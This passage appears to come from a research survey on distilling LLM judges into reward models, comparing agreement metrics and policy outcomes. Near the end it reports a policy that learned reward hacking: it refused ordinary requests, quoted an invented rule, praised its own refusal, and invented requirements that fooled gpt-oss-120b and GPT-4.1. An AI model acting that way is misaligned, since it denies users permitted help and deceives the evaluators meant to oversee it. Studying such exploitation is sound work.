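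When PaLM 2 Large was the judge, detailed instructions and written reasoning raised its agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, but the student's agreement fell from 77.9% to 74.2%. Lee and colleagues do not explain the drop. Written reasoning may have pushed the judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1, which would leave less information about close calls in the soft labels.

None of these numbers shows how often student and judge agree with each other, because they can be wrong about different pairs. If one agrees with people on a share $a$ of pairs and the other on a share $b$ of the same pairs, their agreement with each other lies between

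$$a + b - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - |a-b|.$$

For 74.2% and 78.0%, that is anywhere from 52.2% to 96.2%.

The same limits apply in the other direction, when a study measures a student's agreement with the judge and the reader wants to know its agreement with people. Raychev and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story as the winner. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. One of their students, with 4 billion parameters, agreed with the judge on 83.2% of the same pairs. From these two figures alone, the student's agreement with the voters could be anywhere from 62.2% to 95.8%.

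### Agreement with the judge

The other three studies compare student and judge directly. Liu and colleagues took their prompts and responses from an open preference dataset, in which a pool of language models had written the responses. Their measure of agreement on the 0-to-9 scores, Krippendorff's alpha, takes into account how far apart two scores are:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same response, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between scores drawn at random from the whole set. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Liu and colleagues multiply it by 100.

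Qwen3-14B, prompted to give a score without reasoning, had an alpha of 41.73 before training and 87.82 after fine-tuning on the judge's scores. For example, if the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, $D_e$ would be about 18, and the typical gap between student and judge (the square root of $D_o$) would shrink from 3.2 points to 1.5.

Not all of this improvement would help a policy. If a model scores every response two points higher than the judge does, the offset lowers its alpha but would not affect GRPO. The improvement looks smaller for pairwise verdicts, which have no scale to get wrong. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B without reasoning chose the same response as gpt-oss-120b in 79.8% of pairs, and fine-tuning raised this to 90.0%. With reasoning, agreement rose from 85.0% to 94.8%.

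Xie and colleagues changed much less of the model, training only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model. For each criterion in a rubric, the language model takes the question, the response and the criterion as input, and the classifier converts the model's internal representation of the last token into a probability that the response meets the criterion. The classifier was trained on GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts. The reward is the average of the probabilities for all the criteria, weighted by each criterion's importance, so the classifier serves as a distilled reward model with one output per criterion.

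Macro-F1 measures agreement between the student and the judge by averaging the F1 scores for the labels "satisfied" and "not satisfied". A label's F1 score is high only if the student gives that label to most of the cases the judge gave it to and rarely to others. Suppose the judge labels 60% of cases "satisfied". A student that labeled every case "satisfied" would agree with the judge 60% of the time, but its F1 scores would be 0.75 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.375.

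Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.443 when prompted for a verdict and 0.835 with the trained classifier. The gap is smaller in plain agreement with GPT-4o across 4,518 verdicts, where the prompted model matched 59.1% and the classifier 84.3%. The prompted model was too lenient. In 33.7% of cases it accepted a criterion that GPT-4o rejected, and in only 4.2% it rejected one that GPT-4o accepted. For example, one question asked which process releases most of the energy in stars, and the response named the fusion of hydrogen into helium. One criterion required the response to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The prompted model accepted the response on this criterion, while GPT-4o and the classifier rejected it.

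Part of the gap may come from the threshold each method uses to separate yes from no. Xie and colleagues tuned the classifier's threshold on development data. They also tried using the prompted model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", which gave 0.449, but they kept that threshold at even odds. A lenient model might have done better with a stricter threshold.

The advantage of training also depends on the task. Xie and colleagues built a second test from general prompts with six criteria each, and measured accuracy weighted by each criterion's importance. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.518 when prompted and 0.875 with the classifier, but the 8-billion-parameter model improved only from 0.888 to 0.914. Fine-tuning the small model to write out its verdicts worked better than the classifier on this test, scoring 0.902. On the science questions, the same fine-tuning scored only 0.708,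 and the larger model gained much more from the classifier, improving from 0.609 to 0.864.

These comparisons are with untrained models of the same size, so they show how much the labels help developers who can only run a small model during training. For developers who can query the original judge, the relevant figure is how far the student falls short of full agreement with the judge.

Strong judges do not fully agree with each other either. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 label about 100 responses that GPT-4o had already labeled, the macro-F1 between the two sets of labels was 0.853. The small classifier's macro-F1 against GPT-4o was nearly as high, at 0.835, though on a different sample. On responses like these, replacing GPT-4o with the classifier may therefore change the reward about as much as replacing it with GPT-5.

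### What the student learns from written reasoning

A distilled model can be trained on a judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning that gpt-oss-120b wrote at three effort settings, and compared the resulting scores with those gpt-oss-120b gave at high effort.

| Effort setting | Average length of the student's reasoning | Training examples | Alpha |
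|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 125,000 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 165,000 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 tokens | 164,000 | 89.34 |

Each step up in reasoning effort makes the reasoning nearly five times as long. The first step adds 6.1 points and the second adds 3.4, although the low setting also had fewer examples, because Liu and colleagues kept only those on which the judge gave the same score as at high effort.

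A larger student can do almost as well without any reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter student, which writes only a score, reached 87.82. When it also received a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt, it reached 89.72, slightly above the smaller student with nearly a thousand tokens of reasoning. (Before fine-tuning, the rubrics had helped much more, raising alpha from 41.73 to 60.90.)

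Liu and colleagues also trained students that never saw the judge's reasoning. These students wrote their own reasoning and were trained with GRPO, which based their reward on how close they came to the judge's score. The 4-billion-parameter student reached 85.10, compared with 85.94 for the one that had first imitated the judge's reasoning. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 85.99 and 89.34, so imitation helped the larger student more. For the students that imitated first, the GRPO stage that followed mostly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to below 1%.

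Raychev and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their evaluator gives only a verdict, so it had no reasoning for students to copy. They tried three ways of training a 4-billion-parameter judge to reason:

| Training of the 4B reasoning judge | Same verdict as the evaluator |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR: fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning when it led to the right verdict | 60.7% |
| Imitating reasoning written by Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
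| GRPO, with a reward for the right verdict | 83.2% |

One likely reason for the difference is that the students imitated reasoning from different sources. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reasoning came from the judge that had also produced the scores. Here the evaluator had learned its preferences from Reddit votes, but the reasoning came from a general model, whose view of a good story may differ from the voters'.

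Raychev and colleagues also gave an extra reward when the student judged a pair correctly in both orders. This had almost no effect, because the bonus doubled the reward of every correct answer in a group and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled the doubling.

In a separate run, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the evaluator started at 59.7% and rose to 61.5%, 64.5%, 68.7%, 71.5%, 79.2% and 82.3% at 50-step intervals over 300 steps. Reasoning students agreed with the evaluator more often than students that gave only a verdict at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the verdict-only students were trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Taking a majority vote over 5 or 16 attempts raised agreement only a little.

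### Fewer labels and unfamiliar responses

A student may need surprisingly few labels. Xie and colleagues retrained the classifier on different numbers of science questions, each with two responses and about 7.5 criteria:

| Training questions | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.767 | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.834 |

Fifty questions amount to about 750 verdicts, whereas the reward models in OpenAI's overoptimization experiments barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The tasks differ, but training also has less to do here, because a linear classifier only has to find a direction in the frozen model's representation that separates met criteria from unmet ones. The representation must already contain this information, since 750 labels could not have put it there. Xie and colleagues used just 500 responses, with 3,766 verdicts in total,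 for the classifier that later supplied the reward for training a policy.

More labels of the same kind don't necessarily help with new kinds of responses. In the main test, as in the training data, half of the responses were reference answers from the dataset, and Qwen3-4B wrote the other half. When Xie and colleagues doubled the test set by adding responses to the same questions from two other models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, the classifier's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741.

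The fall must be larger on the new responses alone, since half of the enlarged test was unchanged. The classifier's plain agreement with GPT-4o was 84.3% on the original half and 74.6% on the whole test. Because both halves contain the same number of verdicts, this implies about 65% agreement on the new half.

Some of this loss occurred because the new responses were evidently harder to judge. The prompted version of the same model, which had not been trained on the original responses, also fell, from 0.443 to 0.394. But the classifier lost more than the prompted model (0.094 against 0.049), which suggests that part of its accuracy was specific to the sources it had learned from. The classifier still scored far higher than the prompted model on the enlarged test.

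Scores fell somewhat less when classifiers were tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on. On medical questions, a classifier trained on science questions scored 0.718, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical questions. On science questions, the medical classifier scored 0.702 and the science classifier 0.754. Each classifier was trained on 350 questions.

### Fixed responses and a changing policy

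All these figures come from responses that existed before any policy trained against the student. Liu and colleagues tested their students on responses from the same dataset as the training examples. Raychev and colleagues trained and tested their students only on stories written by people, although the students would later judge stories written by a language model. Only Xie and colleagues tested their student on responses from new sources, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and neither model had been optimized to get high scores from the classifier. A policy in training is optimized to get high scores, so its responses could lower agreement further.

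Agreement also weighs all mistakes equally, while training does not. Raychev and colleagues show this for online preference optimization with the DPO loss. For a pair of responses, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in that loss, with the response that the evaluator prefers first. The correct label gives the loss $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and a reversed label gives $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The gradients differ by

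$$\nabla_\theta \ell_- - \nabla_\theta \ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta.$$

The effect of a wrong label therefore depends on how the policy's parameters affect that pair. Suppose two students each misjudge 10% of pairs, so both have a static agreement of 90%. One makes its mistakes on unrelated pairs, and their effects on the policy largely cancel. The other always prefers the story with a dramatic opening line, so every mistake pushes the policy the same way.

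The student can also influence which pairs the policy learns from. Raychev and colleagues had the student judge each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Two students with the same accuracy could therefore train the policy on different pairs, and a static test does not measure this difference either.

In each of the four studies, a student with lower static agreement trained a policy that the study's evaluators rated higher. Agreement was 74.2% against 77.9% for Lee and colleagues, 85.94 against 87.82 for Liu and colleagues, 79.2% against 82.3% for Raychev and colleagues, and 0.835 against 0.864 for Xie and colleagues. These gaps are two to four points, and with test sets of this size some of them could be partly chance. A static test can still identify a student that has learned little from the judge, such as the story judge that stayed near 60%. But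 it is a poor guide to which student will train the best policy among those that have learned most of what can be learned from the judge's labels.

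## Experiments that compare the two rewards by the policies they train

A fair test of the two methods would train the same policy twice with the same judge, once on the judge's own scores and once on a reward model distilled from it. Lee and colleagues came closest to this test, using summaries of Reddit posts. To save computing power, they used the smallest PaLM 2 model, Extra-Small, as the judge in both runs. In one run, the judge labeled pairs of summaries beforehand, and they trained a reward model on the labels. In the other, the judge scored each new summary from 1 to 10. Both runs started from the same Extra-Small policy and used REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

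### The same judge, queried or distilled

Human raters then ranked the resulting summaries from best to worst, without ties.

| Comparison | Share of wins | Share of wins at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Directly rewarded policy against the starting policy | 74% | 65% |
| Distilled-reward policy against the starting policy | 68% | 59% |
| Directly rewarded policy against distilled-reward policy | 60% | 56% |

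The last column gives estimates for summaries of equal length. Raters tend to prefer longer summaries, and training had made the summaries longer, so Lee and colleagues corrected for length with a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths. After the correction, the directly rewarded policy still leads, but its lead over an even split falls from 10 points to 6. The uncorrected differences are statistically significant, but Lee and colleagues report no significance test for the corrected ones.

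They suggest that the direct run did better because the reward model had copied the judge imperfectly and had become stale. But the runs also differed in the kind of judgment they used. The reward model learned from pairwise choices, while the direct run used scores. This judge was bad at pairwise choices, agreeing with people on only 62.7% of pairs and often choosing by position. Scoring each response separately avoids this position bias, so the direct run may have started with better judgments.

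The prompts differed too. For the pairwise labels, the judge received a long definition of a good summary and wrote out its reasoning first. For the scores, it received a short instruction and gave only a number. Changing the prompt can have as large an effect as the one measured here. When Lee and colleagues distilled PaLM 2 Large twice and changed only the labeling prompt, raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt with reasoning 59% of the time. The difference in prompts may therefore have helped the distilled run, though a much smaller judge may not benefit in the same way.

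Lee and colleagues also chose which version of each policy to evaluate. They took four versions with high rewards, had another language model compare their summaries with the starting policy's, and read a dozen examples themselves. This would tend to remove versions that had learned to exploit the reward. The 60% therefore applies when developers stop training at a good moment, and a longer run without such checks could give a different result.

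Guo and colleagues used a much stronger judge, PaLM 2 Large, and asked it for pairwise choices in both arms. Their main comparison, again on Reddit summaries, had human raters pick the best of four summaries:

| Policy | Chosen as best |
|---|---|
| Online DPO on the judge's fresh preferences | 58% |
| Offline DPO on existing human preferences | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model trained on human labels | 6% |
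| Reinforcement learning on a reward model distilled from the judge | 3% |
| Tie | 26% |

The gap between 58% and 3% may not come entirely from the rewards, because the two policies also learned by different algorithms. Guo and colleagues therefore trained another policy with online DPO, using preferences from the distilled reward model instead of the judge. This policy beat the one that had learned from the same reward model by reinforcement learning, so the algorithm explains part of the gap. But the new policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on the judge's preferences.

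This is the best evidence that distillation itself costs something. The judge, the starting policy, the algorithm and the pairwise form were all the same, and both policies learned from their own fresh responses. The loss also looks larger than in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, which makes sense if a small reward model has more trouble imitating a large judge than a small one. (Guo and colleagues followed the training procedure of Lee and colleagues, who built all their reward models from PaLM 2 Extra-Small.)

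The weak point of this comparison is that Gemini Pro judged it rather than people. Policies trained on the judge's fresh preferences tended to write longer responses, which both language models and people often prefer. Guo and colleagues checked for the effect of length in the human comparison by grouping summaries by length, and online DPO on the judge's preferences had the highest quality ratings at any given length, but that check didn't include the policy trained with online DPO on the reward model.

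### Scores or pairwise verdicts

The result of Lee and colleagues could occur even if distillation does no harm, provided that scores are a better form of feedback than pairwise choices. *Direct Advantage Regression* compares the two forms with the same judge. On 1,000 Reddit examples, Qwen2-72B agreed with people on 75.0% of pairs when it scored each summary separately and on 71.4% when it compared them. The advantage of scoring ranged from 0.2 to 7.5 percentage points for the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and was 15.6 points for Llama-3-70B.

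These figures probably make pairwise judging look weaker than it is. The paper measures accuracy in each order of the summaries and averages the two results, so a judge that always picks the first summary gets 50%. Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities before picking a winner, which lets a strong preference in one order outweigh a weak one in the other.

The paper then trained Qwen2-7B policies, querying Qwen2-72B as the judge throughout training. GPT-4-Turbo compared the policies' responses with the starting model's, and the results are averages over three runs. The table also gives the average response length in characters.

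| Feedback and algorithm | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices, online DPO | 78.5% (207) | 89.8% (654) | 83.6% (45) |
| Scores, RLOO | 80.2% (162) | 88.3% (379) | 84.6% (49) |
| Scores, PPO | 65.9% (146) | 72.9% (185) | 82.2% (29) |
| Scores, fine-tuning on the best of four responses | 98.1% (409) | 88.3% (502) | 84.4% (51) |
| Scores, direct advantage regression | 98.3% (250) | 92.7% (362) | 85.8% (51) |

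RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt. It finishes within two points of online DPO on all three tasks, and on helpful dialogue it is slightly behind. The four methods that learned from scores differ much more from one another, by 32 points on summaries. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered far more than the form of the feedback. (PPO was also hard to tune in these experiments, so its low figures may not reflect what it can do.)

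The paper attributes the success of its own method partly to the finer information in scores. The published settings suggest a different explanation. With $\hat{A}$ for a response's normalized advantage, its weight in training is

$$w = \min\left\{\left(\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{0.1} e^{\hat{A}/0.05},\; 20\right\},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi_t$ the policy that wrote the response. When the two policies are close, the first factor is about 1, and the weight reaches its limit of 20 at $\hat{A} = 0.05 \times \log 20 \approx 0.15$. A response that is 0.15 standard deviations above average gets the same weight as one that is two standard deviations above. At 0.15 below average, the weight is only 0.05. So the method mostly learns from the better responses and ignores the rest, which takes much less information than a score provides.

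Because they trained on scores, the reinforcement learning methods needed only a fifth to a third as many judgments as the preference methods to reach their best results. Their responses were shorter, so they might have done better in a comparison at equal length.

None of these policies learned from a reward model distilled from the judge, so we can't use the experiment to rank the two methods. It shows that the form of the feedback changes the final policy only a little when the judge is strong. With a judge as inconsistent as PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the form of the feedback could still explain much of the 60%.

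### A weak judge during training or a strong one beforehand

Developers often can't afford to query their best judge on every rollout, so they must choose between querying a weaker judge throughout training and distilling the stronger one into a reward model before training starts. Three experiments are relevant to this choice, but their results conflict.

Guo and colleagues repeated their Reddit experiment with judges of three sizes and had Gemini Pro compare the resulting policies with the earlier ones. The third row of the table always uses the reward model distilled from the large judge.

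| Online DPO won against | Extra-Small judge | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting policy | 82.3% | 86.9% | 95.2% |
| Offline DPO on human preferences | 35.8% | 46.7% | 82.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the distilled reward model | 41.3% | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 50.4% | 63.9% | 87.5% |

Querying the Extra-Small judge during training produced a worse policy than distilling the large judge, even though the querying method used the better algorithm. With the Small judge, the two methods performed about equally well. Human raters gave the policy trained with the Extra-Small judge 3.41 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.95 for the policy trained with the large judge.

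The results of Lee and colleagues point the other way. Against the same starting policy, the policy trained directly on the Extra-Small judge's scores won 74% of comparisons, and the policy trained on a reward model distilled from PaLM 2 Large won 71%. After correcting for response length, the figures are 65% and 59%. For helpful dialogue they are 66% and 63%, without the length correction. Raters never compared the two policies directly with each other, so the evidence is indirect, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

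Both teams used the same judges and the same Reddit task, but Lee and colleagues prompted the small judge for scores, while Guo and colleagues prompted it for pairwise choices. When a judge picks by position, averaging its probabilities over the two orders gives values near 0.5, but online DPO still requires one response to be labeled as preferred. Many of the small judge's labels may therefore have been close to random. That would explain the disagreement, although nobody has tested it by comparing scores and pairwise choices from this judge under the same training algorithm.

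Xie and colleagues got better results with distilled reward models than with a prompted judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science questions, each with its own rubric, and changed only the source of the reward. In four runs, the reward came from classifiers built on frozen Qwen3 models of different sizes and trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. In the fifth, it came from Qwen3-8B, which was prompted to check each criterion and given no additional training. GPT-4o then scored each policy's answers to 100 new questions by the weighted share of criteria they met.

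| Source of reward | GPT-4o's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| Distilled 0.6B classifier | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Distilled 1.7B classifier | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| Distilled 4B classifier | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Distilled 8B classifier | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| Prompted 8B judge | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The best distilled classifier leads the prompted judge by 0.049, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily and account only for uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Each policy comes from a single training run, and a second run with a different random seed could have changed the order. Picking the best of four classifiers after seeing their results also favors distillation. The four classifiers average 0.575, slightly below the prompted judge.

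GPT-4o was also both the teacher and the evaluator. If GPT-4o tends to accept a correct formula as a full derivation, the classifier would learn this tendency from the labels, and the policy would learn to write formulas without derivations, which GPT-4o would then accept. A policy trained against Qwen3-8B would learn to fit that judge's tendencies instead, which wouldn't raise its score from GPT-4o. The checks by Xie and colleagues don't establish how much this contributed to the classifier's lead over the prompted judge. They compared GPT-5's verdicts with GPT-4o's on a fixed set of responses, not on the trained policies' answers. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, members of the research team preferred the 1.7B classifier's policy to the starting policy on 72 and the starting policy on 6. This shows improvement over no training, but it doesn't test the lead over the prompted judge.

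Xie and colleagues also tested the policy trained with the 1.7B classifier on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions whose answer key doesn't depend on GPT-4o's preferences. The policy's accuracy, averaged over four orders of the answer options, rose from 33.5% before training to 38.8% after. They give no figure for the policy trained with the prompted judge, so this test doesn't compare the two rewards.

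No run used GPT-4o itself as the prompted judge, so the experiment compares a strong judge's distilled verdicts with a weak judge's direct ones and can't show what distillation lost. GPT-4o could have judged every rollout in such a run for only about $125. That estimate assumes the same price per response as the GPT-4o labeling, which cost about $2.43 for 500 responses. By the checkpoint that Xie and colleagues compared, each policy had produced 25,600 rollouts, from 800 steps with eight questions per step and four rollouts per question.

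The savings in judging time are clearer than the difference in quality:

| Measurement | Distilled 1.7B classifier | Prompted 8B judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total judge time up to the comparison | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours | 10.7 |
| Judge time for 50 validation responses | 31.1 seconds | 492.0 seconds | 15.8 |
| Elapsed time for the whole run | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min | 1.26 |

The classifier is faster partly because it is smaller; the prompted judge has 4.7 times as many parameters. The classifier also needs only one forward pass for each criterion, while the prompted judge has to generate its verdict as text. The 50 validation responses involved 385 criteria, and each took the classifier 0.08 seconds and the prompted judge 1.28 seconds. But using the classifier shortened the whole training run by only 21%, because judge calls run in parallel and training also includes generating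 responses and updating the policy.

### Why the larger classifiers did worse

On fixed responses, the 8B classifier agreed with GPT-4o more often than the 1.7B classifier did. It nevertheless trained the worst policy of the five. With one run per classifier this might be bad luck, but the rewards late in training suggest a cause. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four rollouts from each of three runs:

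| Source of reward | Average reward on these rollouts | Average standard deviation within a group | GPT-4o's score on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.7B classifier | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| Distilled 8B classifier | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| Prompted 8B judge | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

The 8B classifier gave nearly every rollout full marks. Xie and colleagues argue that this left GRPO with almost nothing to learn from. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation may have made this worse by turning a difference of 0.0005, which is probably noise, into a full unit of advantage.

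The last column shows that the 8B classifier's full marks were also undeserved, because GPT-4o gave its policy only about half the available credit. The gap between the reward and GPT-4o's score is 0.49 for the 8B classifier, 0.27 for the 1.7B classifier and 0.11 for the prompted judge. One answer from the 8B classifier's policy repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it zero. These gaps are rough, because the rewards come from 32 training rollouts per run and the scores from separate test questions. Still, both classifiers overrated their policies more than the prompted judge did, even though they had been trained to imitate GPT-4o.

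The 8B classifier was the most accurate of the four before training, but afterwards it no longer separated good answers from bad. This is consistent with staleness, but confirming it would require measuring the same gap at the start of training. The classifiers output probabilities, and a classifier can correctly identify which criteria are met while giving probabilities that are too high from the beginning.

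### Separating staleness from imperfect imitation

Better labels or a larger reward model would help with imperfect imitation, while staleness calls for fresh labels.

Separating the effect of staleness from that of imperfect imitation takes at least three runs with the same judge and the same algorithm. The first queries the judge on every rollout, the second uses a reward model trained once, and the third retrains the reward model at intervals on the judge's labels for recent rollouts. Suppose the resulting policies score 68, 60 and 66. Of the 8 points lost with the fixed reward model, staleness accounts for the 6 that retraining recovers, and imperfect imitation accounts for the other 2. The fixed reward model should be trained on as many labels in total as the retrained one, since otherwise part of the 6 points might come from having more data.

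None of the experiments above includes the retrained reward model. Guo and colleagues say that retraining would greatly complicate training and raise its cost. Because their reward model was not retrained, its win rate of less than 30% reflects the combined harm from imitation and staleness.

The retraining experiments of Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi and the reweighting method of Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, both described earlier, indicate that staleness causes part of the gap between a distilled reward model and a directly queried judge. Reweighting uses no new labels, so its benefit must come from fitting the reward model to the responses the current policy produces. Neither result shows how much of that gap retraining could close.

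The comparison of online and offline DPO by Guo and colleagues measures the value of fresh responses in another way, without any reward model. The offline policy learned from human preferences between existing responses, and the online policy from the judge's preferences between its own. Human raters compared the two:

| Task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
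|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The source of the labels differs here as well, but people both wrote the offline labels and judged the results, which should have favored the offline policy. With two other preference losses, raters preferred the online version in 65% and 71% of summary comparisons and the offline version in 4% and 2%. The timing also fits, since old feedback was useful at first and harmful later. On summaries, the offline policy's win rate against the starting policy fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online policy's kept rising and overtook it after 4,000 steps. A distilled reward model should be less affected because it can score new responses, though less accurately.

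*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) has a design that could answer the question more directly. The policy, Claude Haiku 4.5, learns to write plans for alignment research experiments. A second copy of Haiku supplies the reward, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert. Opus reasons for up to 32,000 tokens, writes a detailed report on a plan and then scores it. The Haiku reward model receives the report but not the reasoning.

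Two further runs provide the upper and lower reference points. In the upper one, the policy trains directly on Opus's scores, which the paper treats as the best achievable result but too expensive for ordinary use. In the lower one, Haiku judges alone, using the grading prompt written for Opus. The paper rates each method by how much of the gap between these two runs it closes and how many Opus evaluations it needs. Developers could use the same measures to compare feedback collected before training with the same amount collected during it, and the difference would show how much worse the results are when the feedback is stale.

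The table below lists what each comparison held constant. Only the comparison in the third row changed just the source of the reward, and it used a language model as the evaluator.

| Comparison | Held constant | Also differed | Evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: small judge queried, or distilled | Judge, starting policy, algorithm | Scores or pairwise labels; prompts | People | Queried judge preferred 60% of the time, 56% at equal length |
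| Guo and colleagues: large judge queried, or distilled | Judge, starting policy | Algorithm | People | 58% against 3% in a four-way choice |
| Guo and colleagues: the same, with online DPO in both | Judge, starting policy, algorithm, pairwise form | Nothing else | Gemini Pro | Reward model won less than 30% |
| Guo and colleagues: smallest judge queried, or large judge distilled | Starting policy | Judge, algorithm | Gemini Pro | Queried judge won 41.3% |
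| *Direct Advantage Regression*: scores, or pairwise choices | Judge, starting policy | Algorithm; no distilled reward model in either | GPT-4-Turbo | RLOO and online DPO within two points |
| Xie and colleagues: GPT-4o distilled, or Qwen3-8B queried | Starting policy, algorithm, questions, rubrics | Judge | GPT-4o, also the teacher | 0.643 for the best classifier, 0.594 for the queried judge |

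## Exploitation of distilled judges, measured by a stronger evaluator

By the end of the policy's training, Xie and colleagues' 8B classifier gave nearly every answer full marks, while GPT-4o gave the same policy about half the available credit. Researchers have to grade a policy repeatedly as it trains to find out when such a gap opens and with which judges.

Later studies have measured this exploitation with the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a strong model stands in for human raters. This reference evaluator labels the training data for smaller models (the students) and regularly grades the policies trained against them, but never supplies the reward. If the reward rises while the reference score falls, the policy is exploiting errors that the student makes and the reference evaluator doesn't. Since the same model provides both the labels and the grades, no student does badly merely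 because it learned a different standard.

The students in that first study were reward models that output a number. In 2026, two teams applied the same design to distilled generative judges and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether a judge should reason before it answers.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length before scoring | Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on Reddit votes, which gives only a verdict |
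| Policies | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters |
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Main form of reward | A score from 0 to 9 for each response | A choice between two responses |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Grading | The reference's scores on 1,000 new prompts | Ratings computed from the reference's choices |

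### Students that answer directly

Liu and colleagues first trained policies against students that output a score without reasoning. Most of the policies eventually received a 9, the highest possible score, from the student that had trained them, even on new prompts, while the reference score collapsed. This happened with students of every size and with all three policies, although the reference score peaked higher and collapsed later with larger students. Size had a similar effect in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), where a policy trained on a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing increasingly long responses, while response length stayed much steadier with a 72-billion-parameter model.

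Liu and colleagues tried KL penalties with four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, using their largest direct-answer student and the Llama policy, but the reference score still fell in every run. This matches Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a penalty did no better than stopping early.

### Students that copied the reference's reasoning

The next students had learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. Policies trained against the 4B and 8B versions again came close to the maximum reward, but this time the reference score rose too. It climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

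Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B student and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, quoted an invented rule against them, and added a favorable assessment of its own refusal. For example, it declined to write an essay about habits worth changing, and gpt-oss-120b judged the refusal correct and gave it a high score.

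The judge's instructions already said to treat any response crafted to win a high score as very poor, because earlier trial runs had produced such manipulation. Liu and colleagues then rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the section of hard technical questions, about level with Qwen3-32B. Policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the trick's success depended partly on the starting policy.

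In a smaller experiment with pairwise judges, the deception was even more effective. The direct-answer student again led to a collapse, while the policy trained with the reasoning student scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard questions. Its responses included made-up requirements and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's requirements, which counted against the rival response.

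Splitting the reward's error into a distillation error and the judge's error explains why the two kinds of student looked so different. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 1, for two useless responses.

| Useless response | Student's score | Reference score | Deserved score | Distillation error | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools only the student | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
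| Fools the student and the reference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The design detects when a policy exploits only the student judge, but not when it exploits the reference as well. Students that copied the reference's reasoning became harder to exploit in ways the reference would score low, and the policy ended up with a trick that earned high scores from both. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy directly on scores from the reference, gpt-oss-120b. That would have eliminated distillation error, but the policy could have learned the same trick, since gpt-oss-120b rewards it.

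### Which part of the students' training mattered

The students that copied reasoning differ from the direct-answer students in several ways, so Liu and colleagues varied one part of the training at a time.

| Judge used for the reward | Policies' reference score |
|---|---|
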